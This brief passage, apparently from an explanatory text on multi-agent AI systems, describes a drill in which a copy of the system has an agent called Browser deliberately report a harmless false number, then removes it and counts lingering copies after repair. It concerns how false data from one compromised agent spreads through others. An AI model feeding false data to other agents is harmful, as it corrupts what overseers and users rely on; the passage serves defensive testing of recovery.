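A developer can test recovery without waiting for an attack. In a copy of the system, the developer could have Browser report a harmless false number, let the agents work for a week, remove Browser, carry out the planned repair, and then count how many copies of the false number remain.
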